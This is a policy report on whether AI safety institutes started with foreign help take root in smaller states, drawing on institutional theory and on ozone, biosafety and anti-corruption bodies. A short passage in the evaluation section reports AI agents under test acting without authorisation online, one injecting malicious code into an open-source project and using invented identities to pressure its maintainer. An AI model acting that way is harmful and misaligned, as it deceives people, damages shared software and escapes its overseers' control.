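# Do AI safety institutions started from outside take root in smaller states?

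## What AI safety institutes are and how outsiders started them in other countries

An AI safety institute (AISI) is a government-backed technical body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks, usually without power to regulate. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first ones in November 2023. By July 2026 such bodies were common. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) lists an evaluation body in eleven of the twenty jurisdictions surveyed, which exclude the United States and China. None of the twenty hosts a frontier developer, a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time.

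Outsiders helped start some of these bodies, as well as research groups working on the same problems. Foreign governments issued invitations, aid agencies announced money for partner countries, and foundations made grants. An institution started this way takes root if it outlasts its first outside support and does the work it was founded for under domestic control. Most of these institutions are under three years old, so it is hard to judge whether they will.

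### What an institute does

The institutes that the UK, the United States and Japan set up in 2023 and 2024 set the model for AI safety institutes. In *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024) found that all three were technical government bodies, limited to the safety of advanced AI and without regulatory powers. They do research, develop standards and help governments and industry work together. Their work centres on evaluations, which test how a model behaves on tasks related to a particular danger, such as cyberattacks or the misuse of chemistry and biology.

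An institute that wants to test a new model before release has to ask the developer for access. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that British law does not oblige companies to agree, so the UK institute relies on their goodwill. In September 2026 it emerged that this goodwill also depends on Washington. The White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from British testers until a US review, Reuters reported in *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026). It reversed the request in October, according to a Telegraph report relayed by Reuters in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days. The UK institute was exposed to this even though it had far more money than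 its peers. In 2024 it had about £50 million a year, while budgets elsewhere were around $10 million and the established institutes employed 20 to 30 people, according to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) by the Washington think tank CSIS.

The institutes' international network published a guide to testing models in 2026, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, that sets out the steps in order. Evaluators first decide why they are testing and define exactly which ability they want to measure. They look through existing public tests, known as benchmarks, and discard those so easy that every strong model scores about the same. They set the prompts and the scoring rules. Then they adjust the prompts and settings to try to draw out the model's best performance, a step called capability elicitation. Skipping this step is dangerous because a badly prompted model looks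 weaker, and so safer, than it is. Finally, they run the full test, keep logs and look for errors.

Frontier testing goes further than this, and it can go wrong. In July 2026, AI agents under evaluation at the UK institute took unauthorised actions on the live internet. One tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and invented identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting it, as Wählisch (2026) describes in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries*. The institute had given the agent internet access and had not actively monitored it. A new body with a handful of staff would presumably find it even harder to contain agents.

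After the tests, the institute reports its findings to its government and usually to the developer, but the public may not see them. Wählisch notes that a company can cite government testing in its own model report without disclosing the findings or saying whether the institute thought the company's response was adequate.

The last step is to share methods abroad. The UK institute gives away Inspect, its software for running evaluations, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes use it. Singapore has a comparable toolkit, Project Moonshot. For a country with little money, free software is probably the most useful thing the institutes produce because it lowers the cost of starting, but it doesn't give the country access to unreleased models.

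An institute can tell a developer that a model is dangerous, but it usually cannot block the release or order a delay, stronger safeguards or another round of tests. Schwab and colleagues found one exception among their eleven jurisdictions, the European Union, whose AI Office enforces the EU's AI Act and can fine developers. Everywhere else, they write, institutes lack authority rather than capability. An institute that criticises a developer also puts its future access at risk, because it must ask the same developer for access next time.

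### From one British taskforce to a network of ten

The British government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023, renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce in September, and turned it into the AI Safety Institute in November, around the time of a summit at Bletchley Park. Companies at the summit committed to independent testing; until then, companies had only briefed officials on the risks of their models. Japan followed in February 2024, and the EU, Singapore and Canada announced or designated similar bodies around the same time. *The Importance of AI Safety Institutes* (Mohanty and Bharadwaj, 2024) notes that this process was already called the "Bletchley effect".

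At the next summit, in Seoul, governments moved from separate institutes towards a network. On 21 May 2024 ten countries and the EU signed the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). They declared a "shared ambition" to develop an international network and listed what its members might share: information about models, evaluations, data sets and technical resources. They qualified almost every item with "may" or "where appropriate", and promised no money. In its press release that day, the UK government presented its own institute as the world's first and the others as similar bodies.

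The signatories and the founding members differ in a way that matters for smaller states. Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the United States are in both groups. Germany and Italy signed in Seoul but did not become founding members, while Kenya became one without having signed. CSIS traces the change to a September 2024 announcement by the US secretaries of commerce and state, Gina Raimondo and Antony Blinken, but gives no reason for it. Germany and Italy were still represented indirectly through the EU, but so was France, which also joined in its own right.

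Countries could become members without having an institute. NIST (2024), the US standards agency that housed the American institute, announced a first meeting of experts from each member's institute "or equivalent government-backed scientific office". That autumn, before the members had met, CSIS noted that neither Kenya nor Australia had clearly said whether it would set up an institute.

The ten members met in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024 and launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, with the United States as first chair. Its *Mission statement* (2024) lists four areas of work: research, common practice in testing, shared approaches to interpreting tests, and inclusion. Inclusion meant sharing information and tools with countries "at all levels of development". The members had also completed a first joint testing exercise, led by technical experts from the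 American, British and Singaporean institutes.

Within about a year, the institutes and their network began dropping the word "safety" from their names. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and put more weight on national security and competitiveness. By then the British one had become the AI Security Institute. In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK became Network Coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (2025) attributes the new name to "evolving priorities" but does not say who proposed it or whether any member objected. Canada has since renamed its own institute using words from the network's new name.

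NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) describes the network more bluntly, crediting the renamed American centre with founding it and stating that the centre will continue to advocate for US interests there. A small member that joined a group on safety in 2024 was in a group on measurement thirteen months later. Some of that difference is only in wording, since the testing continued and measurement was always most of what the institutes did.

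The same ten members met again in Seoul in July 2026, alongside a machine-learning conference. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the meeting coincided with the completion of the network's first best-practice document, the guide to automated evaluation described above. The members wrote the guide for third-party evaluators, the organisations outside the developers that test models for businesses and governments. They assumed that these evaluators would use existing tests and often be short of money, so the guide suits newcomers. But it leaves out much of what a government worried about a dangerous model would need: adversarial testing of safeguards, tests of AI agents, studies of whether a model helps a person do harm, and the interpretation of results. The network plans to give agents particular attention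 next.

### Which countries count as smaller states

In this report, a "smaller state" is a country with no frontier AI developer and little influence over countries that have one. The first part of this definition comes from Schwab and colleagues, who call their group "AI middle-powers" and use California's legal threshold for a frontier model, which is more than 10^26 computing operations in training. France and Canada are their boundary cases. Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada both train general-purpose models, but their estimated computing power puts them below that threshold.

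Population and income are both poor ways to sort countries here. India has more people than the United States and Singapore has fewer than many cities, yet the institutes of both study models built by companies elsewhere, whose development neither government can stop. Singapore and Switzerland are rich and Kenya is not, but all three must deal with developers they can neither license nor tax. An income test would also exclude interesting cases. Schwab and colleagues rejected a definition based on economic advancement partly because Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding duties on AI providers in their sample.

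A smaller state is defined here as having little weight as well as no frontier developer, because the lack of a developer alone would group the UK with Kenya. The UK has access to many frontier models before release and coordinates the network, and the EU can fine developers. Neither counts as a smaller state here, although the events of September 2026 showed how quickly Washington can suspend British access. Weight is a matter of degree, so there is no clear cut-off. Japan and South Korea are harder to place than Kenya, and a reader could reasonably classify them differently.

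### Three channels, and the difference from imitation

The easiest way to start something abroad is to invite a government into a network, which gives it a seat and a reason to find somebody to fill it. For example, Kenya's Special Envoy for Technology, Philip Thigo, represented the country in San Francisco, where it was the only African member, as KBC's *Kenya Joins Inaugural International AI Safety Network in San Francisco* reported. But membership is easily mistaken for an institution. Wählisch lists Kenya among the countries that have established a comparable institute, while Schwab and colleagues, who went through Kenyan law and policy as part of their survey, name no Kenyan body among the safety and evaluation institutes they found.

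Foreign aid brings money on the donor's timetable. At the San Francisco launch, USAID, then the American government's aid agency, designated $3.8 million for one fiscal year to strengthen research, skills and the safe use of AI in its partner countries, according to NIST's fact sheet on the launch (2024). The purpose included research on the risks of AI-generated images, sound and text.

The third channel is philanthropy. At the same launch, the Knight Foundation, an American charity, committed $3 million to scholarship in line with the network's research agenda on synthetic content. NIST names no recipient institution in a smaller state for either sum, so the two commitments illustrate how the channels work but do not show that either channel founded anything. The network's members had settled the research agenda before the funders announced their commitments, and a laboratory that wanted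 the Knight money would have to fit its work to that agenda.

Outside seeding does not include imitation, in which a government likes a foreign idea and pays for its own version. Nearly every institute borrowed from the British design, so the term would otherwise cover them all. Singapore gave the role of safety institute to its existing Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, whose $37 million in set-up funding dates from 2022, before any AI safety institute existed. Canada pledged C$50 million of its own money. Germany, which had stayed out of the network, decided in June 2026 to create an institute after a domestic debate about whether attackers could use Anthropic's Claude Mythos model against its financial system.

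A body was started from outside if it would not have opened at about the time it did without an outsider's money or invitation. There is often not enough public information to tell. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that bodies abroad were often set up "with UK assistance" without saying what the assistance was. If the UK gave only advice and free software, a body would still count as imitation, but not if the UK paid salaries. A country can also combine imitation with outside involvement, as Singapore did when it paid for its own centre and joined the network.

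### Why have one at all?

Both the founders and the critics of these institutes have reasons to care about countries without frontier developers. The AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* (2026) reports that network members agreed a model's safeguards may work differently across languages and cultures, which is hard to check from London or San Francisco. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) argues for an African institute that would evaluate frontier models itself, with access to advanced computing power and expertise from the continent. CSIS thought that developing countries might notice risks the existing members had missed, but that members without technical depth would slow the network down.

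*Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) objects to the institutes' whole design, arguing that they exist to watch frontier models for dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control, while the AI systems already in use across the Global South fall outside every one of their mandates. If that is right, a new institute in Nairobi could fulfill its mandate perfectly and still miss the harms nearest to it. It would also have no power to stop a release and no guarantee of seeing a model beforehand. These limits raise the question of why a country that builds no frontier models would want such an institute.

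## How to tell whether an institution has taken root

A government with no frontier developer may want an AI safety institute for the tests it would run or for the standing it would bring. The two motives are hard to tell apart at launch because both lead to a name, a director and a seat at international meetings. Scholars of law, development and organisations have long studied institutions that one country copies from another or funds in another, and three of their theories give different reasons why such an institution might fail. None of the theories is about AI, so each needs some adapting.

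### Borrowed law

Berkowitz, Pistor and Richard (2001), in *Economic Development, Legality, and the Transplant Effect*, ask why similar legal codes work well in some countries and badly in others. They argue that law works when people understand it well enough to use it. People who use a law have a reason to want good courts, and judges and lawyers who understand it can develop it as needs change. A country gets neither benefit if it imports a law without adapting it and its people don't already know the law's basic principles. The resulting weakness is the "transplant effect" of the title.

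They tested the idea on 49 non-socialist countries. Ten were "origins", such as England, France and Germany, which developed their formal law largely on their own. The other 39 were "transplants", which received theirs from abroad, mostly in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. A transplant counted as "receptive" if it had adapted the law to local conditions or if its population was already familiar with it, and 11 of the 39 qualified. Japan qualified because it adapted the law. Its drafters began with French models, settled on German ones and left room for local custom. Australia qualified because English settlers brought a law they already knew. Colombia met neither condition, having copied Spain's commercial code of 1829 almost blindly.

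The authors then measured "legality", meaning how well legal institutions worked between 1980 and 1995. They took five survey scores, covering the efficiency of the courts, the rule of law, corruption, and the risks that a government would seize property or break contracts. They combined these into one index using principal components analysis, which finds the weighted sum that captures the most variation. Finally they regressed the index on the type of transplant, the legal family and membership of the OECD, the club of mostly rich countries, and dropped whatever made no significant difference. This left:

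legality = 16.73 − 3.02 × (unreceptive) − 2.06 × (French legal family) + 4.27 × (OECD member)

Each bracket is 1 if the country belongs to the group and 0 if it doesn't. An unreceptive transplant therefore scores about three points lower than an otherwise similar country, which is 70% of a standard deviation. Receptive transplants score as well as origins. How a country took in its law mattered somewhat more than whose law it was, and the result held with doubtful countries reclassified and with a different index for 1997–98.

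Wealth is hard to separate from the transplant effect in these data, so they don't prove the effect. Of the 21 origins and receptive transplants, 18 belonged to the OECD, against 4 of the 28 unreceptive ones. Settlers also brought more to Australia than familiarity with English law. And a country can end up far from its group's average. Kenya, India, South Korea and Singapore all count as unreceptive, yet Singapore's government is now a standard benchmark for competence.

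The theory predicts that an AI safety office will succeed where the government has adapted the British design to a local purpose, or where officials already know similar work, for example from a cybersecurity agency. One sign of adaptation is that officials compared several designs before choosing, as Japan's drafters did. It also matters whether any ministry or regulator would use the office's findings, because otherwise nobody has much reason to defend its budget.

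### Form without function

Some government bodies survive for decades without doing their work. *Looking Like a State* (Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews, 2012) attributes this partly to isomorphic mimicry, in which an organisation gains legitimacy by resembling organisations that succeeded elsewhere rather than by producing results. If funders and governments reward this resemblance, copying is the safer choice and staff have little reason to try anything new.

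In the Solomon Islands, a foreign assistance mission's showcase projects were a modern jail and courthouse that cost millions of dollars. The courthouse was used twice in its first year while a backlog of 800 cases kept growing. In Mozambique, reformers rewrote the public finance laws and installed a new information system. On a scorecard designed by donors, the country averaged a B for laws and procedures and a C for putting them into practice. Officials said nobody had asked them what kind of system they needed.

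Pritchett and colleagues add a second mechanism, premature load bearing, in which outsiders ask a new organisation to do too much too soon. An example would be expecting a five-person AI office to test autonomous agents in its first year.

The evidence that mimicry causes failure is weaker than the idea's popularity suggests. The researchers chose their cases because they knew them well, and their cross-country figures show only that state capability grows slowly. At their average pace since independence, the 15 weakest countries would need 672 years to reach Singapore's level, but this is a straight-line projection and would be the same if war or poverty had caused the slow growth.

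Still, the theory predicts that an AI safety office will acquire its visible parts early, namely its name, website, network membership and workshops. It also predicts that the office will begin testing late, if at all, and will remain in good standing anyway. Such an office is a demonstrative institution, which signals commitment but does little of its stated work.

### Answering to whoever pays

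Pfeffer and Salancik set out resource dependence theory in *The External Control of Organizations* (1978). Davis and Cobb's *Resource Dependence Theory* (2009) traces the theory's account of power to the older, simpler idea that A has power over B if A controls something that B values and cannot get elsewhere. Organisations try to limit this power while giving up as little independence as possible. They give up the least by finding another supplier. They can also form alliances, or give the supplier a seat on the board, which trades some control for support. The most drastic option is a merger.

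Much of the early evidence came from American companies, and Davis and Cobb warn that it compared whole industries, so the patterns may not hold for single organisations. Small groups that depend on foreign aid are a closer comparison for AI safety institutions started from outside. In *Hands in the Pockets of Mercurial Donors*, AbouAssi (2012) followed four Lebanese environmental charities, each with a budget of around $100,000 a year, as two foreign aid agencies changed their priorities over four funding cycles.

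One charity changed its projects to match what agencies were funding. It planted trees when an agency was funding rural development, served older people when the agency switched to welfare, and then ran projects on citizenship and elections. Another refused to apply whenever the agencies' goals moved away from the environment. A third found an environmental angle on each new theme, but stopped applying to one agency when it turned to human rights. So dependence doesn't fully determine how an organisation behaves. A statistical analysis in AbouAssi's dissertation, also titled *Hands in the Pockets of Mercurial Donors*, found that charities were more likely to adjust when the money was critical to them and came from few sources.

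An AI safety office with a single large funder is therefore likely to drift towards that funder's interests, whether the funder is a foundation, an aid agency or the national treasury. Even an office without foreign funding would depend on foreign developers for access to unreleased models.

The most useful difference between the theories is in what they predict when a government takes over funding from a foreign donor. If resource dependence is right, the institution's agenda should shift towards what the government wants. If mimicry is the main problem, little will change unless the government starts asking for results. The transplant effect suggests checking whether anyone in the country was already using the institution's work.

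### Can an empty office fill up later?

Pessimists about copied institutions may be too impatient. *Of Institutions and Butterflies* (Krause 2013) replies to Pritchett and colleagues that governments copy one another constantly and often successfully. Meiji Japan took its postal system from Britain, its police from France and its army from Prussia. Nobody fully understands why a foreign institution works, so it can make sense to copy a good one first and adapt it afterwards.

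Krause even defends governments that copy insincerely to collect aid, since this can be cheaper than raising taxes. The harmful case, which Krause calls institutional ventriloquism, is when foreign-funded advisers plan and carry out a reform because the state is too fragmented to act for itself. The World Bank and ODI, the British think tank where Krause worked, studied eight post-conflict countries and found that seven had tried to introduce multi-year budget frameworks but only one had succeeded.

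An office that does nothing yet may also be worth keeping. *Understanding Institutional Weakness* (Brinks, Levitsky and Murillo, 2019) describes how governments can bring about real change by "activating" long-dormant rules. Levitsky and Murillo note in *Lessons from Latin America* that starting to enforce an existing rule is often easier than changing the law. If a new AI model threatened a country's banks, a government with an idle AI office could start hiring into it at once, while one without an office would first have to agree on a mandate and find a budget.

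This is the strongest reply to the pessimists, and it is partly right, but it applies better to rules than to laboratories. A dormant rule needs almost no upkeep, whereas people who can test models leave if they have nothing to test. An idle office can preserve the legal power to hire, spend and request access, but an office consisting of a website and a network seat has none of these powers. A country also doesn't need an existing office to respond to a crisis. Germany had no institute when worries about Claude Mythos led it to create one.

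Institutions can change their purpose. UNU-WIDER, the United Nations University's development economics institute, gives the example of South Africa's tax system, which was built under apartheid and later served redistribution. But that system already worked, so the example doesn't show that an institution that exists in name only will start to work. UNU-WIDER suggests that reform may go better if it starts with the desired economic activities instead of the desired institutions. For AI, this would mean testing models in an existing laboratory first and creating the institute later. Singapore came close to this when it gave the role of AI safety institute to an existing university centre.

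### Persistence, ownership and function

Persistence, ownership and function are the three parts of taking root, and each needs signs that an outsider can check.

| | Signs that count | Signs that can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | Work continues for two full budget years after the first outside support ends; the body also survives the departure of its founder or founding government | The first funder renews its grant; the website stays up |
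| Ownership | A law or cabinet decision establishes the body; the national budget covers its core costs; its leaders choose projects that no foreign partner proposed | A minister announces it; its director is a citizen |
| Function | The body runs tests and publishes findings; a ministry, regulator or developer changes a decision because of them | Staff hold workshops, write strategies and attend meetings |

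The two-year rule is a judgement call. An office can run on leftover money and equipment for the first year after its donor leaves, so the second year's budget is better evidence that someone in the country wants to pay for it. If the outside support was an invitation without money, the two years start when the minister or envoy who accepted it leaves the post. A renamed institution counts as the same one if its staff and mandate carry over, as they did when the British institute replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name.

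For function, it helps to ask what would have happened without the office. Brinks and colleagues define an institution's strength in this way. Call the outcome without the institution *po*, the outcome with it *io*, and the outcome its rules aim for *io′*. Then:

strength: S = io − po

ambition: A = io′ − po

They prefer S to the share of the goal achieved, S/A, because the share favors institutions that set low goals. Suppose nobody else would test any models. An office that plans ten tests and runs six has a strength of 6 and a share of 0.6, while an office that plans one test and runs it has a strength of only 1 but a share of 1. Counting tests is a crude measure, since one good test can matter more than six bad ones.

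Brinks and colleagues wrote about sets of formal rules, which they distinguish from the organisations that carry them out, so applying their measure to an office goes beyond its original use. But their caution to judge an institution by the goal written into its rules, rather than by its creators' wider hopes, applies well to offices too. An office with a mandate to test models shouldn't fail the measure because AI is still dangerous.

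Each sign also needs three possible answers: yes, no and unknown. If a published national budget itemises every agency and leaves the office out, the office has no budget line of its own. If the government doesn't publish that level of detail, the answer is unknown. When no test results have been published, the answer is usually unknown too, because institutes often report privately to governments and developers. An official statement that the office has run no tests would make the answer no.

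Two invented cases show why the three criteria need separate scores. In the first, a foreign aid agency gives a government $600,000 over two years to open a national AI safety office. The grant ends, the founding director leaves and the opposition wins an election. The new government passes a law establishing the office and puts its four staff on the public payroll. Three years later they have written a strategy, hosted eleven workshops and attended every international meeting, but they tell a parliamentary committee that they have never tested a model. The office passes on persistence and does fairly well on ownership, since the country supplies the law, the money and the staff, but it fails on function.

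In the second case, three researchers at a university receive an 18-month foreign grant to test whether chatbots' safeguards work in the country's two main languages. They find that four popular models refuse dangerous medical requests in English but often comply in one of the local languages. They publish the results, and the health ministry withdraws a chatbot from its clinics. When the grant runs out, two of the researchers move abroad and their unit closes. The unit meets the test of function but not persistence, so it hasn't taken root. The foreign money probably still did more good here than in the first case, so a funder who looked only at survival would misjudge both cases.

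### Why a young institute cannot pass yet

An institution must be at least three years old to pass the persistence test, because its first grant lasts at least one year and it must then survive two budget years without that grant. A younger institution can fail by closing, but its survival mostly shows that the first funder is still paying.

Early counts are easy to misread because institutes still on their first grants have not yet been tested. Suppose outsiders helped start ten institutes in 2024, and by the end of 2026 two have closed while eight are still on their first grants. The failure rate so far is 20%, but the eight survivors can't yet be counted as successes, and the final rate could be anywhere from 20% to 100%. Statisticians call such data censored, because observation stops before the outcome is known.

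Ownership is easier to establish early, at least on paper, since a parliament can pass a law in the first year. But a law that nobody has tried to break is little evidence that the institution has taken root. In Democracy Paradox's *Daniel Brinks on the Politics of Institutional Weakness* (2021), a podcast interview, Brinks observes that people think of institutions as strong "when maybe they've never been challenged". An office's independence is likewise untested until the office has had to publish something its government or a developer disliked.

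An institution can show that it functions within a year or two, so even a young one can meet this criterion. Judging that one has failed takes more care, because demanding results too early would repeat the mistake of premature load bearing. A simple compromise is to treat a lack of results in the first two years as "not yet" and to check whether the work is growing. This also provides a way to test the argument that form comes first and function later. If an office has still run no tests after five years, or after a crisis in which its government needed some, there is little reason to keep waiting.

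### Two hard cases

A university group with local staff and foreign grants only partly meets the test of ownership, because it lacks a domestic core budget. Its leaders and students may all come from the country, and the university may pay for the building and some salaries, but the research would stop without foreign foundations. The group can still meet the test of persistence if it replaces its first foreign funder with another and keeps working.

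An institution's accounts alone won't show who sets its agenda. The Lebanese charities took money from the same two agencies but behaved quite differently. Better evidence would be a grant the group turned down, or a project it kept going after the funder lost interest. The number of funders also matters, because a group with five foreign grants of similar size can manage without one of them, while a group with a single large grant probably has to heed its funder's wishes. It seems fairer to record such a group as domestically led and foreign-funded than to give a single yes or no on whether it has taken root.

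The other hard case is a state office that depends on one powerful patron, such as a minister or a president's adviser, and may have no foreign money. *Donor Networks and NGOs*, a commentary on work by AbouAssi and Tschirhart, cautions that models of donor influence may not fully fit public bodies, because these also answer to their own administration and can put national priorities ahead of a donor's. That protects the office from foreign funders, but the patron still has the same kind of power over it that a sole donor would have.

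A law guaranteeing an AI office's independence may not help much. Brinks and colleagues cite research by Gretchen Helmke on Argentina's Supreme Court, whose justices legally had life tenure during much of the twentieth century. Governments broke that rule so often that justices tended to side with a president early in the term, then shift towards the likely successor near its end. The director of an AI office whose budget depends on one minister faces a similar incentive.

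The main test is whether the office survives its patron's departure, but some signs are visible earlier. The office is safer if its money comes from a ministry's regular budget rather than the patron's discretionary fund, its staff hold permanent civil service posts, and several ministries use its findings. The best evidence would be that the office published a finding that embarrassed the patron and its budget didn't shrink afterward.

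## What happened to earlier institutions started with foreign money

AI safety bodies are too young to show what happens after a foreign funder leaves. But since the early 1990s, outsiders have helped start ozone offices, biosafety regulators, anti-corruption commissions, human rights institutions and policy research institutes, each in several countries at once. Evaluators revisited some of them ten or more years later. Four things might explain why some kept working: a funder renewed the money, a treaty required the country to do the work, people in the country wanted it done, or the office had a routine task with a deadline.

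### Ozone offices

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 commits countries to stop making and using chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the CFCs once common in refrigerators. Each country has to control imports, arrange training for customs officers and technicians, and report every year how much of each chemical it used. In developing countries, this work is usually done by a national ozone unit, a small government office that receives grants from the treaty's Multilateral Fund.

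Carvalho and Maranion (2026), in *Assessment of the Funding Requirement for the Replenishment of the Multilateral Fund*, put these grants at about $210 million since 1992, for units in about 146 countries. That is 5% of everything the fund has approved, or roughly $1.4 million per country over 34 years. Each grant now lasts three years, up from two, and pays at least $60,000 a year. Carvalho and Maranion expect the units to need another $44.9 million for 2027–2029, and they assume the same amount for each of the next two three-year periods, through 2035. For 2027–2029 they also budget almost as much, $39.4 million, for the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), whose regional teams advise the units and run meetings where ozone officers compare problems.

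The recipients have some control over this money. Developing countries hold seven of the fourteen seats on the committee that oversees the Multilateral Fund. When the committee limited grant renewals to the end of 2010, the treaty's members warned in a decision, published by the UNEP Ozone Secretariat, that the limit could affect these countries' capacity to comply. The grants continued. Independent evaluators rated this support the most effective of the fund's non-investment project types (UNEP Ozone Secretariat 2012).

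The ozone units have lasted and they do their work. But most of them still receive outside support, so their survival doesn't show whether they would last without it.

A better test comes from countries the fund didn't cover. The treaty classed the formerly communist countries of Europe and Central Asia, known as countries with economies in transition (CEITs), as developed countries, so they could not draw on the Multilateral Fund. The Global Environment Facility (GEF), a separate international fund, gave nearly $183 million to 18 of them between 1993 and 2007. Much of this money helped companies switch to other chemicals, and some of it supported ozone units. The GEF Evaluation Office's *GEF Impact Evaluation of the Phaseout of Ozone-Depleting Substances* (2010) studied four of the countries in depth, drew on field studies in ten more and reviewed documents for the remaining four.

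The nine countries that had joined the European Union kept updating their laws, and their governments kept paying for the work. In several of the other nine, the ozone units weakened once support from the Global Environment Facility (GEF) stopped. Russia and Ukraine had no identifiable ministry staff actively managing ozone policy. Kazakhstan's unit relied on outside contracts instead of the national budget, and Turkmenistan's depended on external funding. The GEF had given most of the non-EU countries equipment and training to recover halon, a firefighting chemical, but in many of them the equipment went unused.

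All 18 countries had treaty targets to meet and yearly reports to file, so a binding duty and a routine deadline were not enough to keep an office going. The EU members also had European law to keep adopting and European programmes that helped pay for it. They were mostly richer too, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of money. It is still the closest to a controlled comparison among the older cases, because the treaty, the type of office and the first funder were the same.

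The GEF later funded some of the weakened units again. Smirnov (2014), in *Terminal Evaluation of the UNEP/GEF project "Continued Institutional Strengthening Support for CEITs"*, assessed an $835,000 grant shared by Azerbaijan, Kazakhstan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan. The grant started three years late in Azerbaijan and two years late in the other countries, partly because UNEP had changed the type of contract it used. As a result, the Azerbaijani unit had 19 months of funded work and the Uzbek unit had 20, instead of the planned 30.

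Even so, the four countries' combined use of ozone-depleting substances fell by 78% between 2009 and 2012, from 138.1 to 30.35 tonnes, weighted by the damage each chemical does. The grant can't explain the whole drop, since the treaty's limits were tightening and another UN project was helping the same countries. But the drop suggests that a small sum can revive a weak office, which supports the argument that an idle institution may be worth keeping. Smirnov was less optimistic about what would follow, because officials went to far fewer regional meetings once the grant ended and national funding did not guarantee that competent staff would stay.

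The deadline also helped by bringing outside scrutiny. Azerbaijan's unit struggled to produce reliable figures, partly because it had not been tracking a chemical that arrived already mixed into the ingredients for insulating foam, and the treaty's Implementation Committee took up the matter. No international committee would question an AI safety office that went a year without testing a model.

Renewed funding therefore looks like the main reason ozone units survived. The treaty mattered too, because it gave rich countries a reason to keep paying and made it obvious when a unit stopped doing its job.

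### Biosafety frameworks

The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety covers international trade in living genetically modified organisms. A country that joins needs rules for deciding which organisms to let in and people who can assess the risks. Before the protocol took effect, the Global Environment Facility began paying the UN Environment Programme to help governments draft national biosafety frameworks, which set out the laws, offices and procedures each country would need.

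In the pilot project, 17 of 18 countries drafted a framework within 16 months. The consultant who reviewed the pilot, in a report held by the GEF Independent Evaluation Office, was satisfied with this but noticed that many governments had not separated promoting biotechnology from checking its safety. A ministry that wants to attract AI companies and also houses the AI safety office would have the same conflict.

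The main drafting project began in 2001 with 100 countries, according to the GEF Independent Evaluation Office's *Terminal Evaluation Review form* (2017). UNEP (2006) counted 124 by the end of 2006. UNEP gave officials step-by-step toolkits, and a later review for the GEF Independent Evaluation Office found that these helped countries start on legislation and institutional arrangements. In 2004 the GEF approved another $14.9 million to help countries use the protocol's online information exchange. The GEF Independent Evaluation Office records that this project reached 112 countries.

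Fewer countries got help putting their drafts into practice. The GEF approved the first 12 implementation projects in November 2001. UNEP ran eight of them, including Kenya's, for about three years each on budgets of $500,000 to $1 million. Seven more UNEP projects started in 2006. The GEF then approved 37 more projects for implementation and related work, according to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Financial Mechanism and Resource Mobilization*. That makes 56 projects, compared with 124 countries that took part in the drafting.

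These figures don't show how many countries ended up with a law in force and staff to apply it. Some may have done so without foreign help, and a funded project could end without a working regulator. *Terminal Evaluation of Selected UNEP-GEF Biosafety Implementation Projects* (Reddy and Risoli, 2012) assessed 15 of the projects. UNEP's summary describes the projects' major outcome as enabling each country to turn its draft into a workable regulatory regime. A project can enable this even if parliament never passes the law.

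The drafts probably appeared so fast because the money was tied to a specific document. The slower second stage may have more to do with the work itself. Refrigerants cross borders all the time, so an ozone unit always has something to license or count. A biosafety regulator has little to assess until somebody applies to import or grow a modified organism, so a government with no applicants can delay its draft law another year with little consequence.

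### Anti-corruption commissions

African governments set up many anti-corruption agencies in the 1990s and early 2000s, with strong encouragement from the World Bank and other donors. According to GI ACE, a research programme on corruption, donors considered it crucial that the agencies be independent of the rest of government. Many separate organisations promoted and supported the agencies, so there is no single budget to compare with the results.

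Williams and Doig (2007), in *Achieving success and avoiding failure in anti-corruption commissions*, wrote that with one or two exceptions these commissions had disappointed both the people of developing countries and the donors. They quoted a 2005 UN Development Programme report that found very few successful examples anywhere. Their earlier study with Watt, *Measuring 'success' in five African Anti-Corruption Commissions* (Doig, Williams and Watt, 2005), gathered the explanations that previous studies had given for success and failure, then checked them on visits to Ghana, Malawi, Tanzania, Uganda and Zambia between July and October 2004.

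The people running the agencies disagreed. When the heads of 17 of them met in Accra in 2014, they all said they were making a difference and complained that they got too little credit, according to Transparency International UK's *Building Anti-Corruption Agencies In The African Commonwealth* (2014). Directors have an obvious reason to think so, but they may be right, since a bribe that an official decides not to take leaves no record. The dispute is about how well the agencies worked, and these 17 still existed in 2014.

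The anti-corruption commissions lacked most of what helped the ozone units. Their mandate was often to lead the fight against corruption as a whole, a job with no deadline or end point. Many of the people they might investigate were in the governments that paid them. Citizens would gain from cleaner government but could rarely tell whether a commission had brought it about, so few had a reason to defend the commission. Formal independence couldn't make up for these weaknesses. An AI office would probably do better with a narrower job, since "keep AI safe" is as open-ended as "end corruption". An office told to test every AI system a ministry wanted to buy would know when it had finished, and the ministry would be waiting for the results.

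### Human rights institutions

Formal rules seem to have done more good in national human rights institutions, such as human rights commissions and ombudsman's offices. The United Nations has promoted these institutions since 1993, and almost 120 countries now have them. The non-binding Paris Principles of 1991 gave governments a common template. *Interrogating form and function* describes the principles as guidelines on independence, jurisdiction, mandate and composition. As with the anti-corruption commissions, no single fund paid for the institutions, so they are better evidence about imported designs than about foreign money.

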